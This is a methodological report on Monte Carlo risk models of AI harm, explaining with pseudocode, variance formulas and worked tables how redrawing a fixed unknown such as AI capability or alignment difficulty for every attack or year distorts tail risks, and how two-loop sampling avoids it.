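# Monte Carlo models of AI harm that redraw a fixed unknown for every attack or year

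## Fixed unknowns, chance events and where a simulation draws them

A Monte Carlo model of risk is a computer program that simulates the same period, often a year, thousands of times with different random numbers. For each uncertain input, the modeller supplies a probability distribution, a range of possible values with a probability for each, instead of a single best guess. In each simulation, called a run, the program picks a value for every input, calculates the resulting harm and stores it. After ten thousand runs, the modeller has ten thousand amounts of harm and can find their average, the share of runs with no harm, or the level that only one run in a hundred exceeds. Chowdhary and Dupuis (2018), in *Distinguishing and integrating aleatoric and epistemic variation in uncertainty quantification*, call this the most straightforward way to carry uncertainty from the inputs of a system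 to its outputs. Its drawback is computing time, since the analyst has to solve the whole system again for every sample.

AI risk analysts borrowed the approach from older fields. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, start its history with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke the failure of a nuclear plant into smaller events and gave each a probability. They also describe Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a framework for cyber risk. FAIR splits losses into how often attackers try, how vulnerable the target is and how much a successful attack costs, and a Monte Carlo simulation then combines the distributions. Models of AI misuse have similar parts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), for instance, multiplies the number of attacks per year by the probability that an attack gets through every step and by the expected harm of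 a successful attack. Other modellers simulate people losing control of AI. *Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, works through six threats, including power seeking and malicious misuse.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers for "state of the art" risk modelling but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, does not define the term. Modellers therefore decide many details themselves, including how often the program draws each input, which is easy to overlook.

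### Chance and ignorance

A gambler owns a trick coin that lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, and she doesn't know which. Her uncertainty about the bias is ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. Even if she knew the bias, she could not be sure of the next toss. This second kind of uncertainty is chance variation, or aleatory uncertainty, which means differences between events that would remain if every parameter were known. The bias is a fixed unknown, an input with one true value that applies to every event in a run. After a thousand tosses she would be almost certain which coin she has, but she would still be wrong about three times in ten when calling the likelier side.

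The textbook test makes the same distinction: more data can reduce ignorance but not chance variation. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) explains this with a simulator of river water, in which one number governing surface runoff is fixed but not known exactly. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) gives an example from flood defence that has both kinds of uncertainty. The highest water level that a levee will face is a matter of chance, while the level it can withstand is a matter of ignorance, as are the parameters of the distribution from which the floods come. The probability of a chance event usually depends on a fixed unknown in this way.

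The distinction between fixed unknowns and chance events matters when a model covers more than one event, because uncertainty about a shared value makes the events dependent, which chance alone does not do. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell (2025) illustrates the distinction with a die that may or may not be balanced, and notes that Bayesian probability can handle both kinds of uncertainty and give one overall measure. Merging them makes no difference for a single coin toss. If a coin is equally likely to have a 70% or a 30% chance of heads, the overall probability of heads is 50%, the same as for a fair coin. But a head on the first toss makes the 70% coin more likely, which raises the probability of heads on the second toss to 58%. With a fair coin it would stay at 50%.

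The usual software does not distinguish fixed unknowns from chance events. Chowdhary and Dupuis observe that analysts commonly represent ignorance with random variables, partly because the computational methods require a distribution for every input. They think this may do little damage when the analyst only wants a rough idea of which inputs matter. They are more worried about regulatory assessments and other uses where the answer depends heavily on the distributions.

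### Three places for a draw

Consider an invented model of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Criminals make 20 attempts a year, and each success costs its victim $5 million. The modeller thinks that the success rate is either 2% or 18%, finds the two equally plausible, and believes that whichever is right holds for every attempt. The program could look like this:

```
for each run:
    rate = pick 0.02 or 0.18          # one draw per run
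    harm = 0
    for each of the 20 attempts:
        if random() < rate:
            harm = harm + 5
    record harm
```

Now move one line:

```
for each run:
    harm = 0
    for each of the 20 attempts:
        rate = pick 0.02 or 0.18      # one draw per attempt
        if random() < rate:
            harm = harm + 5
    record harm
```

Both programs use the same distribution for the success rate, so a published paper's table of inputs could be identical for the two. In a run of the first program, the criminals face one success rate all year, whereas in a run of the second, the rate varies between 2% and 18% from one attempt to the next, as if the gambler took a new coin from a mixed bag for every toss. Redrawing the rate for each attempt narrows the distribution of total harm, because high and low draws offset each other within each run.

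Drawing an input inside the loop is correct if the input differs between attempts. Doing so for a fixed unknown is an error, which this report calls "redrawing". The same error can occur in a simulation that loops over years. For example, if a quantity keeps one value for a whole decade, a simulation of that decade redraws it by drawing a new value every January instead of once at the start of the run.

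A draw can also go astray without any loop over attacks. Say that an attack has two steps, breaking into a network and then taking over its administrator accounts, and that both depend on whether the attackers' AI system can write working exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. That ability is a shared unknown, a single fixed unknown on which several inputs depend. The modeller can draw it once and use it twice:

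```
can_exploit = pick yes or no
step_1 = chance_of_entry(can_exploit)
step_2 = chance_of_takeover(can_exploit)
```

or draw it separately wherever it appears:

```
step_1 = chance_of_entry(pick yes or no)
step_2 = chance_of_takeover(pick yes or no)
```

If a simulation draws an AI system's ability to write exploits separately for each stage of an attack, in some runs the system can write them when the attackers break in but not once they are inside. This mistake is easy to make in a spreadsheet. Copying a random-number formula into a second cell creates a second, independent draw, whereas a reference to the first cell reuses its value. Nuclear analysts call the dependence lost by copying the formula "state-of-knowledge correlation".

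To separate the effects of ignorance and chance, an analyst can simulate many years for each draw of the fixed unknowns. This is called two-loop sampling, or "2D" Monte Carlo in *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017).

### Sorting the inputs of an AI model

The organisation that attackers target varies from one attack to the next, and would still vary if the modeller knew everything about their habits. This is chance variation, so the simulation should draw the target inside the loop.

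Whether a particular attempt succeeds is also a matter of chance, given the success rate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use language models as stand-ins for human experts. They tell the models that the probability of success at a step varies between attempts with the attacker's skill and the target's defences, and ask for the mean across all those attempts. Both the outcome of an attempt and its probability of success vary by chance. The mean probability is a single number, and experts who disagree about it are disagreeing about a fixed unknown.

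Whether the AI system can execute a step at all is a different kind of unknown, because if every attacker uses the same system with the same tools, all 20 attempts depend on the same fact. A modeller who puts 50% on the system being capable is expressing uncertainty about that fact. A program that redraws it for each attack instead simulates a world in which about half of the attempts involve a capable system.

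The difficulty of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) looks like a fixed unknown that applies to the whole world. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, argues that the probability that the alignment problem "turns out to be easy" is the best early way to tell low-risk worlds from high-risk ones. This assumes that a world is either easy or hard and stays that way. If a ten-year simulation instead redrew the difficulty every year, with easy and hard equally likely, only about one run in a thousand would have ten easy years, and the low-risk worlds that Bates wants to distinguish would almost disappear from the results.

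Each of these labels applies to a stated period and population. For one AI model in service this year, alignment difficulty may well be a single unknown value. Over ten years developers will train several generations, and a technique that worked on one may fail on the next, so some of the difficulty could be new each time. A simulation can represent this by drawing a general level of difficulty once per run and a deviation for each generation. The weight given to each part is a judgement about AI development.

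The distinction between chance and ignorance also applies outside AI. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) lists differences in component lifetimes under chance and the unknown failure rate of a new technology under ignorance. Both can apply to a new type of component, because individual units last for different lengths of time and nobody has yet measured their failure rate. The strength of a levee picked at random from a whole country varies with the pick, though each levee's own strength is fixed.

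A distribution alone doesn't show how often a simulation should draw from it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. One input to their models is the hardest task that an AI system can complete on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. A user can fix this value or give it a distribution, and the paper gives two reasons for using a distribution: uncertainty about what the system can do, or attackers who use several systems of different ability. The distribution could be the same in both cases, but uncertainty about one system that everybody uses calls for one draw per run, while a mixture of systems calls for a draw per attacker, or per attack if attackers switch between them.

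### Expected annual harm and the harm of one year

In the invented model, a success rate of 18% means an average of 3.6 successful attacks a year, or $18 million in harm. A rate of 2% means $2 million. These figures are the expected annual harm, which is the average harm per year for given parameter values. No actual year costs $18 million, because losses come in multiples of $5 million. At a rate of 18%, about one year in fifty has no successful attacks, and about one in twenty has seven or more.

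The expected annual harm depends on the unknown rate, so it has its own probability distribution, with equal chances of $2 million and $18 million. The same is true when engineers assess a building or a bridge. In *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* (2020), the probability of failure is itself uncertain when it depends on a fixed but unknown parameter. The harm in a particular year has a wider range of possible values because it also depends on chance. The distribution that includes both the uncertainty about the rate and the effect of chance is called the predictive distribution.

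An exceedance curve is a convenient way to compare the two. For each level of harm it gives the probability that the harm is greater. These are four points on each curve for the invented model, with one draw of the rate per run:

| Level of harm | Probability that expected annual harm is greater | Probability that the harm of the coming year is greater |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | 66% |
| $10 million | 50% | 37% |
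| $20 million | 0% | 14% |
| $30 million | 0% | 3% |

The probability of a year with losses above $20 million is about one in seven, although someone who read the middle column as a forecast of losses would conclude that such a year cannot happen. How often these years occur depends on the rate, so it need not be once in seven. They make up more than a quarter of all years if the rate is 18%, and almost never occur if it is 2%.

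The two columns measure different things, but published work does not always word them differently. Murray and colleagues report the output of their cyber models as expected annual economic damage, and their plots show how uncertain that mean is. The upper tail of such a plot shows how high the average might be, and the harm in a bad year could be well above it. In the methodology paper, they give as a sample claim that one can be 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion, which fits a distribution of means. In the abstract, however, they promise statements about the probability that annual damages exceed some amount. Read literally, that is a claim about the harm in a single year, which a distribution of means cannot support without a further model of chance. They do warn that their estimates capture uncertainty about the mean and probably understate total risk where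 harm has a fat tail, meaning that very large losses are not especially rare.

The choice between the two depends on the decision. Expected annual harm may be enough for somebody who cares only about average losses. Paté-Cornell considers it insufficient for a risk-averse decision maker, who gives extra weight to the extremes, and describes risk by the chances that losses exceed different levels. Somebody setting a limit on how bad any one year may be needs the curve for the harm that occurs.

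## What probability theory says redrawing does to the results

In the invented model of cyberattacks above, harm exceeds $20 million in about one year in seven if the program draws the success rate once per run, but in only about one year in 23 if it redraws the rate for each attempt. Redrawing also reduces the share of years with no successful attack from 34% to 12%. Average harm is $10 million a year in both versions, so a modeller who checks only the average will not spot the mistake.

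These effects follow from the ordinary rules of probability, and a modeller can work out their size without running a simulation.

### The variance of the number of successes

Suppose there are N attacks and each succeeds with probability p, which the modeller does not know. Her distribution for p has mean m and variance v, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean and its square root is the standard deviation. If each attack counts as 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, the number of successes is the sum of N terms, each 1 or 0.

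The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, whether or not the terms are independent. Every attack has an overall probability m of success in both programs, so the mean number of successes is Nm in both.

The variance of a sum has one part for each attack and another for each pair of attacks. Each attack contributes m(1 − m), the variance of a single yes-or-no event. Each pair contributes its covariance, which is the probability that both attacks succeed minus the m² that two independent attacks would have. If the program redraws p, the attacks are independent and the covariance is zero. If it draws p once, two attacks both succeed with probability p², and the average of p² is m² + v, so the covariance is v. Pairing each attack with each of the others gives N(N − 1) pairs, and the totals are:

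```
p drawn once per run:    variance = N m (1 − m) + N (N − 1) v
p redrawn per attack:    variance = N m (1 − m)
```

Lenders face the same problem, because borrowers who depend on the same economy tend to default together. Palaisti (2026), in *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation*, gives this formula for the number of defaults among n borrowers. Palaisti also points out that two distributions of the shared default probability can have the same mean but different chances of mild and severe outcomes.

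If the program redraws p for every attack, v does not appear at all, and the whole distribution of successes is the same as if the modeller had entered the single number m. Anything she learned from interviewing experts about how uncertain p is has no effect on the results.

The missing term, N(N − 1)v, grows roughly with the square of the number of attacks, so adding more attacks to the simulation makes the error worse. The term is zero for a single attack, which is why merging ignorance and chance did no harm for one toss of the trick coin. When a run has many attacks, redrawing p for each one makes the share that succeed settle close to m in every run. If p is drawn only once per run, the share settles close to that run's p, and the modeller is as uncertain about the share as she was about p.

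Checking each attack's probability separately would not reveal the problem. *Serialization Tax in Shared-Latent Exchangeable Decisions* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies software that scores items one at a time and then acts on the group, such as a film recommender that decides whether a list contains enough films the user will like. In the paper's smallest example, two items each have a 50% chance of success. The probability that both succeed is 50% if a single coin flip decides both, but 25% if each item has its own flip. Testing the items one by one would find the 50% chance for each item correct in either case.

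### An AI system that may be unable to do the step

A developer's analysts think there is a 10% chance that a new AI system can carry out a certain step of an attack. If it can, each attack that uses it has a 20% chance of success. If it can't, no attack succeeds. They expect 100 attacks in the coming year.

The mean probability of success is 10% of 20%, or 2%, which gives an average of two successes in 100 attacks. The variance of p is 0.1 × 0.2² − 0.02² = 0.0036. If the program redraws the capability for every attack, the variance of the number of successes is 1.96 and the standard deviation is 1.4. If it draws the capability once per run, the formula adds 9,900 × 0.0036 to that variance, which raises it to 37.6 and the standard deviation to 6.1.

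| Successful attacks in the year | Probability with one draw per run | Probability with redrawing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 10% | 87% |
| 3 or more | 10% | 32% |
| 5 or more | 10% | 5% |
| 10 or more | 10% | 3 in 100,000 |
| 20 or more | 5% | practically zero |

With one draw per run, nine runs in ten have no successes and most of the others have around 20. The average is two, but only about one run in 4,000 has between one and nine successes. With redrawing, 87% of runs fall in that range.

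In the top row, redrawing makes a successful attack look far more likely than it is. Lower down, it makes a year with ten or more successes look about 3,000 times less likely than it is. Looking only at the top row could therefore make redrawing seem like a cautious mistake. Palaisti proves a related result for the standard model of loan defaults. If the average default rate is held fixed, stronger dependence between borrowers raises both the probability that nobody defaults and the probability that everybody does.

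The two programs still give different results when the number of attacks is large. Zhang and colleagues consider the probability that the share of successes will pass a threshold between the two possible values of an unknown rate. As the number of items grows, the true probability approaches the probability that the rate is the higher value. If the program averages the rate separately for each item, its answer approaches zero when the mean rate is below the threshold and one when it is above. For the AI system here, the probability that more than 5% of attacks succeed tends to 10% with one draw and to zero with redrawing. The probability that more than 1% succeed tends to 10% with one draw and to 100% with redrawing.

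### Inputs that are partly fixed

Dividing v by m(1 − m) gives the correlation between the outcomes of any two attacks, here called r. The variance with one draw per run then becomes:

```
variance = N m (1 − m) × [1 + (N − 1) r]
```

The correlation is 0 if the modeller knows p exactly. It is 1 if p must be either 0 or 1, in which case all the attacks succeed or all of them fail. In the example above it is 0.18, which multiplies the variance by 19 when there are 100 attacks. Even a correlation of 0.01 would almost double it.

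Many inputs to models of AI harm are only partly fixed. An attack's chance of success might have a general level, which depends on the AI system, and vary around that level because some targets have better defences. Only the variance of the general level belongs in v. Variation between targets adds no further variance, since m(1 − m) already includes all the chance in a single yes-or-no outcome. When an expert gives a wide range for a success probability, the modeller therefore needs to ask how much of that width comes from uncertainty shared by all attacks.

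Or suppose that attackers make 25 attacks with each of four AI systems, and that each system has an independent 10% chance of being capable. The program should make four draws per run, one for each system. The average is still two successes, but the standard deviation is 3.3 and the chance of at least one success is 34%. In practice, developers use similar methods and data, so if one system is capable, the others are more likely to be. The right answer therefore probably lies between the results for one draw and four.

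The correlation determines the standard deviation but not every probability in the table. A beta distribution for p with the same mean (2%) and variance, which puts most of the probability close to zero, gives a 25% chance of at least one success, compared with 10% when the system either can or can't do the step. *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022) describes the mean and the correlation as the quantities that matter most for the number of defaults on a set of loans, except at the extreme percentile. That percentile may be what most interests someone modelling catastrophes, and estimating it requires thinking about the whole distribution of the shared unknown.

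### A hazard that repeats every year

A modeller might think there is a 20% chance that AI alignment is hard. If it is hard, misaligned AI carries a 5% risk of catastrophe each year, and if it is easy there is no risk. Both programs give a 1% probability of catastrophe in the first year.

| Period | Risk with one draw per run | Risk with redrawing each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0% | 1.0% |
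| 10 years | 8.0% | 9.6% |
| 50 years | 18.5% | 39.5% |
| 100 years | 19.9% | 63.4% |

If the model draws the difficulty of alignment once per run, the risk of catastrophe can never exceed 20%, because alignment is easy in 80% of runs. If it redraws the difficulty during the run, a long enough simulation almost always ends in catastrophe.

The correct order is to calculate the risk over the whole period for each possible value of the hazard, then average the results. Structural engineers do this when they calculate how likely a building is to sway past its limit during its design life. *Monte Carlo Integration with adaptive variance selection* (2019) first calculates the lifetime failure probability for fixed values of the uncertain parameters, then averages over those parameters. A tutorial from the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2024) warns that engineers who divide a lifetime into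 intervals must allow for the dependence between failures in different intervals.

Averaging the hazard first overstates the chance of at least one catastrophe, unless the hazard is known or the period is a single year. The chance of surviving T years at a yearly hazard h is (1 − h)^T. This curve flattens as h rises, so the average chance of survival is higher than the chance of survival at the average hazard.

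The size of the error from redrawing depends on the length of the period. Jalayer and Ebrahimian (2020), in *Seismic reliability assessment and the nonergodicity in the modelling parameter uncertainties*, examined a concrete frame exposed to earthquakes and found the error quite small when the product of the time interval and the standard deviation of the failure rate is small. In the alignment example, the standard deviation of the yearly hazard is 2 percentage points. Over ten years the product is 0.2, and redrawing raises the estimated risk by a fifth. Over 50 years the product is 1, and redrawing more than doubles the estimated risk.

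They also describe the error as conservative, which is reasonable for an engineer checking whether a frame is strong enough. Overestimating a risk is less clearly a virtue in AI policy, because a government that has to divide its attention between several risks may neglect the others if a programming mistake has doubled its estimate of one. The error also stops being conservative if the accidents are serious but survivable and the question is how many there will be. With the same yearly probabilities, the chance of three or more accidents in 50 years is 9% with one draw per run and 1.4% with redrawing.

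The programs also differ in how past years affect the hazard. Suppose that 20 years pass without a catastrophe. The chance of this is 36% if alignment is hard and 100% if it is easy. Multiplying by the prior probabilities of hard and easy alignment gives 7.2% and 80%, so the updated probability that alignment is hard is 7.2 divided by 87.2, or 8%. The hazard for the following year falls from 1% to 0.4%. In a survivable version of the example, a single accident would prove that alignment is hard, and the hazard would rise to 5%.

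With redrawing, the hazard stays at 1% whatever happened in earlier years, because each year's difficulty is unconnected to the last. A modeller who believes that a long record of safe operation should lower the estimated hazard, or that a bad accident should raise it, is already assuming a hazard that persists from year to year.

A year without a catastrophe provides little evidence about alignment if AI systems were too weak to cause one. Older years should also get less weight if each new generation of systems brings partly new difficulties.

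### Steps and barriers that depend on the same unknown

In the examples so far, redrawing does not change the average number of events, but it can when a model multiplies probabilities that depend on the same unknown.

In a model with three safety barriers, each barrier fails with the same probability p. The modeller has no idea what p is and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the program draws p once, all three barriers fail with probability p³, which averages 1/4. If it draws p separately for each barrier, each failure probability averages 1/2, so the probability that all three fail is 1/8. With ten barriers, drawing p once gives the correct answer of 1/11, while redrawing it gives 1/1,024.

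For k barriers, the mean of p^k is at least m^k, and strictly greater if there are two or more barriers and any doubt about p. The earlier algebra shows this for two barriers, where the mean of p² is m² + v. *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (2019) states the same relation in terms of the correlation r, as m² + r m(1 − m). With more barriers, high values of p count for more in the average. A developer that adds a fourth barrier of the same design gets much less protection than redrawing suggests, because if the first three fail, the design is probably bad.

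The same problem arises when a model redraws an ability for each step of an attack. If three steps all need the same ability, and there is a 10% chance that the AI system has it, the whole attack also has a 10% chance of being feasible. A program that draws the ability separately at each step needs three successful draws, and the probability of that is one in a thousand. The expected harm comes out 100 times too low, so the error matters even to someone who only cares about the average.

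A model can redraw an unknown both across steps and across attacks. Suppose there is a 10% probability that the AI system is capable, and an attack has two steps, each of which succeeds half the time if the system is capable and never otherwise. In a year with 100 attacks, the expected number of successes is 2.5 and the chance of at least one is 10%. If the program redraws the capability at every step of every attack, the expected number falls to 0.25, but the chance of at least one success rises to 22%. Redrawing across steps lowers the expected number, while redrawing across attacks raises the chance of at least one success, so a reader who saw only one of these figures could easily misjudge the direction of the error.

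The inequality assumes that the unknown moves all the probabilities in the same direction. A shared unknown that helps one item and hurts another can make the total less variable, so Zhang and colleagues keep track of the sign. Suppose an AI system's skill with software flaws helps attackers break in but also helps defenders detect the attackers afterwards. If the chance of entry is p and the chance of escaping detection is 1 − p, again with a uniform p, the average probability of getting through both steps is 1/6. Redrawing p for each step gives 1/4, which is too high.

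Drawing a shared unknown once accounts for only one of the reasons barriers fail together. In *Uncertainty analysis in fault tree models with dependent basic events*, Pedroni and Zio study fault trees, which are diagrams of how small failures combine into a large one. They distinguish dependence between the events from dependence between the analyst's estimates of their probabilities. A stolen administrator password that opens two barriers at once makes their failures dependent even if the modeller knows every probability exactly, so the model needs a separate term for this dependence.

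When a model adds up the harm from several pathways, redrawing the unknown for each one still leaves the mean unchanged but narrows the spread. Suppose ten kinds of misuse each have an expected annual harm of $10 million and a standard deviation of $10 million, which comes entirely from the same uncertainty about what an AI system can do. The total has a mean of $100 million. Its standard deviation is also $100 million if the harms rise and fall together, but only about $32 million if each pathway has its own draw.

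### The objection that only the probability matters

Some people think this overemphasizes the distinction between kinds of uncertainty, because a probability expresses what a person believes given what she knows. Her doubt about whether the AI system is capable is one reason she doubts that an attack will succeed, and after taking everything into account she puts the probability of success at 2%. On this view, it seems unnecessary to ask how much of the 2% is ignorance and how much is chance.

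Winkler (1996), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessment*, writes that "at a very basic level, uncertainty is uncertainty" and calls attempts to distinguish between types of it questionable. He accepts that practical concerns motivate the distinction, such as how to structure a model and what information to gather, but he would prefer analysts to address them directly.

The objection is correct for a single event, but when there are several, 2% for each attack is an incomplete statement of belief because it leaves out how likely the modeller would think a second attack was to succeed if the first one had. In the capability example, she should raise her estimate to 20%, since a success proves that the system can do the step. Whether two attacks depend on the same fact is a question about the structure of the model, so Winkler's advice to tackle such questions directly doesn't support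 redrawing. A modeller who drops the words "aleatory" and "epistemic" still has to decide where the program makes the draw.

A theorem of Bruno de Finetti, who held that probability is only degree of belief, leads to the same conclusion. Events are exchangeable for a person who considers every order of the same successes and failures equally likely. If a modeller considers an endless series of attacks exchangeable, then, according to *Exchangeable Bernoulli distributions* (2021), the series is a mixture of series in which the attacks are independent and all have the same probability of success. To simulate such a mixture, a program draws a probability once and uses it for the whole series. The program is the same whether or not the modeller believes in a true success rate.

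Redrawing corresponds to the special case in which the mixture has only one member. Someone with those beliefs would still put the chance of the next success at 2% after seeing 100 successes in a row, which hardly anyone who is unsure about an AI system's abilities would do.

Forecasts for the separate attacks also don't show which of these beliefs a modeller holds. *Bayesian Forecasting of Extreme Values in an Exchangeable Sequence* notes that, after any set of observations, each of the next observations has the same updated distribution. A list of forecasts for the next hundred attacks would therefore repeat the same number a hundred times, whether or not the attacks are dependent.

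The theorem needs an endless series. In a short series, events can be exchangeable and still make each other less likely. *Exchangeable Bernoulli distributions* gives −1/2 as the lowest possible correlation between any two of three exchangeable events that each have a probability of one third. Three equally matched gangs trying to steal the same cryptocurrency would reach this limit if exactly one of them were sure to get it. A shared success rate can't produce a negative correlation, and treating the gangs as independent would make the number of thefts look more variable than it is. Where attackers compete for one prize, the modeller has to simulate the competition as well as draw the shared unknowns once.

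Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it. Chabridon (2020), in lecture slides, describes the distinction as more a matter of the analyst's choice than of nature. But Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen also warn that ignorance can make random events dependent, and that an analyst who misjudges the character of an uncertainty may overlook this dependence. Their two simple examples, a system of components and reliability over time, are much like the barriers and the yearly hazard above.

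Their test for the labels does not always settle where in the program a draw belongs. A government may have to decide on a policy with no prospect of first learning how hard alignment is, and by their criterion a modeller could then call the difficulty aleatory. If the difficulty has one value for all the simulated years, the program should still draw it once. The placement of the draw depends on whether the events share the value, not on whether anyone can investigate it.

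### Decisions that depend on the difference

The average is sometimes enough to make a decision. Suppose that every successful attack costs $5 million, and that a government wants to minimise average losses but must choose a safeguard today and cannot revise the choice later. Expected harm is then $5 million times the expected number of successes, and redrawing across attacks does not change it. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about film recommendations. If the value of a list is the sum of the values of its films, choosing a list requires only the average value of each film. This does not hold for a program that redraws an unknown across the steps of one attack, because that changes the average itself.

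The average number of successes is no longer enough to calculate expected harm if each successful attack does more damage than the one before, for example because emergency services are already busy. Zhang and colleagues combine two older theorems to show that whenever harm accelerates in this way, its expected value is at least as high with a shared unknown as with independent events that have the same average. If harm grows with the square of the number of successes, the 100 attacks in the capability example have an expected harm of about 42 units with one draw per run, but 6 units with redrawing. If the first success does all the damage, as when somebody steals a secret and publishes it, redrawing overstates the expected harm, because it gives an 87% chance of losing the secret when the true figure is 10%.

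The amount of money an insurer needs for bad years also depends on the whole distribution. To have enough for all but the worst year in a hundred, it would need to cover 25 successful attacks, or $125 million at $5 million each. If its program redraws the capability for every attack, it will calculate only six attacks and $30 million. Selling more policies would not spread the risk, because all the customers face the same AI system and more policies mean more claims in the same bad year.

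The objection is weakest on the value of learning, which matters even to someone who only wants the lowest average cost. Suppose a safeguard costs $8 million and stops all 100 attacks. Expected harm without it is $10 million, so it is worth buying. Now suppose a test could show for certain whether the AI system can do the step. There is a 90% chance that the test would make the safeguard unnecessary, so testing first would cut the expected cost of the safeguard from $8 million to $0.8 million. The developer should be willing to pay up to $7.2 million for the test.

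A program that redraws the system's capability for every attack has no fixed capability for a test to discover. A result today has no bearing on later attacks, so the program, taken at face value, implies that the test is worthless. According to *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2*, one reason for engineers to keep ignorance separate from random variation is that it lets them explore what they could gain from more information. For AI developers, that information might come from a capability evaluation before release or from the first few attacks. Ten failed attempts would cut the probability that the system is capable from 10% to about 1%, and a single success would raise it to 100%.

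Even where redrawing the unknown could change a decision, it often doesn't. Zhang and colleagues prove that acting on the wrong distribution loses little if it is close to the right one, and they add that even a large gap may leave the best action unchanged. They also measured the effect on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. In cases with many items, much doubt about the user's taste and a decision close to the borderline, software that kept the shared unknown raised the average payoff from 0.696 to 0.723 in one version of the data and from 0.691 to 0.715 in a larger one. Using it selectively improved the payoff over all users by only 0.006 to 0.012. Models of AI harm often meet the first two conditions, since they involve many events and a great deal of doubt about something those events share, though film lists are very different from AI catastrophes.

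If the uncertainty about the shared unknown is small, a modeller can often ignore the problem. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) allow engineers to replace an uncertain parameter with its average once they have plenty of data and the remaining uncertainty is narrow. They still advise modelling the two kinds of uncertainty separately, since mixing them can bias the results, and they complain that many engineers still mix them. Under the variance formula, the replacement is roughly safe when (N − 1)r is well below 1, so a correlation that is harmless with five attacks may not be harmless with 500. Few developers have enough data on real attacks to be confident that the correlation is that small.

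In a study of nuclear plant safety, researchers at PNNL, a US Department of Energy laboratory, set out to classify uncertain inputs in different ways and see whether the insights relevant to the decision stayed the same. A modeller of AI harm can do the equivalent by running the model once with the uncertain input drawn inside the loop and once with it drawn outside, then comparing the figure on which the decision depends. If only average losses matter and the two averages agree, she doesn't need to choose between the versions. If the figure is the chance of a catastrophe within 50 years, the choice could change it by a factor of two, and she has to say which version she believes and why.

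## How two-loop sampling works

Two-loop sampling draws the fixed unknowns in an outer loop and simulates the chance events in an inner one. Helton and Sallaberry, in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis*, divide such an analysis into a probability space for chance, another for ignorance, and a model of the system. The program looks like this:

```
for each of M outer draws:
    draw all the fixed unknowns together
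    for each of K inner runs:
        simulate one year with those values held
        record the year's harm
    make one exceedance curve from the K years
```

In each outer draw, the program picks one value for every fixed unknown, such as whether the AI system can write exploits and how well it can plan. It then simulates K years in which those values stay the same while the targets and the attackers' luck change. The K amounts of harm give one exceedance curve, which shows how harm would vary from year to year if those values were correct. Repeating this for M outer draws gives M curves.

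The program has to draw the unknowns together because they may be related. A system that writes good exploits probably also plans well, and a program that drew each skill independently would simulate too few systems that are good at both. The *Uncertainty Quantification* chapter of the manual for Dakota, software from Sandia National Laboratories, describes a sampling package that can account for such correlations.

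Sometimes the unknown is how much events differ from each other. Alhussain and Oakley (2017), in *Eliciting judgements about uncertain population means and variances*, mention a study of milk in which contamination varies between milkings and nobody is sure of its distribution. Here the outer loop can draw a mean and a variance, and the inner loop can then draw milkings from the distribution they define. Experts find it hard to put a range on a variance, so Alhussain and Oakley ask about proportions instead. If exam marks follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60, an expert who is certain that between 25% and 45% of students score from 60 to 70 implies a standard deviation between 6 and 15.

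They also doubt that an expert who forecasts a single observation allows for her uncertainty about the variance, since she may just use her best estimate. Experts asked how many attacks will succeed next year may do the same, and their ranges could then leave out much of the ignorance that the outer loop is meant to represent.

### Reading the curves

Suppose criminals make 50 attacks a year with a new AI system. The modeller's distribution for their success rate is Beta(1,9), which has a mean of 10%. It gives most weight to low rates but has a long tail of high ones. Someone who began by thinking every rate between 0 and 100% equally likely would have this distribution after watching eight attempts fail.

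The expected number of successes is 50 times the success rate. It averages 5, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of about 0.3 to 14.2. Each possible rate also has its own exceedance curve, so the result is a family of curves, as Johnson, Oberkampf and Sallaberry explain. The Dakota manual calls a plot of the whole family a "horse-tail" plot.

Hundreds of overlapping curves are hard to read, so analysts summarise them. For the 95th percentile curve, they take each level of harm in turn and find the probability that 95% of the draws stay below. The mean curve is the average of the probabilities at each level. In this example, the curves are:

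| Successful attacks in the year | 5th percentile curve | Median curve | 95th percentile curve | Mean curve | Redrawing for each attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 25% | 98% | practically 100% | 85% | 99% |
| 5 or more | 0.001% | 31% | practically 100% | 42% | 57% |
| 10 or more | practically zero | 0.3% | 93% | 16% | 2% |
| 15 or more | practically zero | 0.0002% | 45% | 6% | 0.007% |
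| 25 or more | practically zero | practically zero | 0.1% | 0.4% | practically zero |

The mean curve is the modeller's forecast for the coming year, so she should put the chance of ten or more successes at 16%. The percentile curves show how much that probability might change if she learned the true success rate. It could fall to almost zero or rise above 90%.

Using the median curve as the forecast would be a serious mistake, because it puts the chance of ten or more successes at only about one in 300. In the bottom row, the mean curve lies above even the 95th percentile curve, because a few very high success rates account for most of the average. A plot of only the median and a 90% band would therefore hide the mean forecast where it matters most to someone worried about catastrophes.

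Analysts can also choose a probability and find the level of harm that corresponds to it. Dakota's *Advanced Model Recursions* suggests choosing a set of probability levels and reporting the range of results at each. Here, the number of successes exceeded in at most one year in ten is 1 on the 5th percentile curve, 6 on the median curve, 18 on the 95th percentile curve and 12 on the mean curve.

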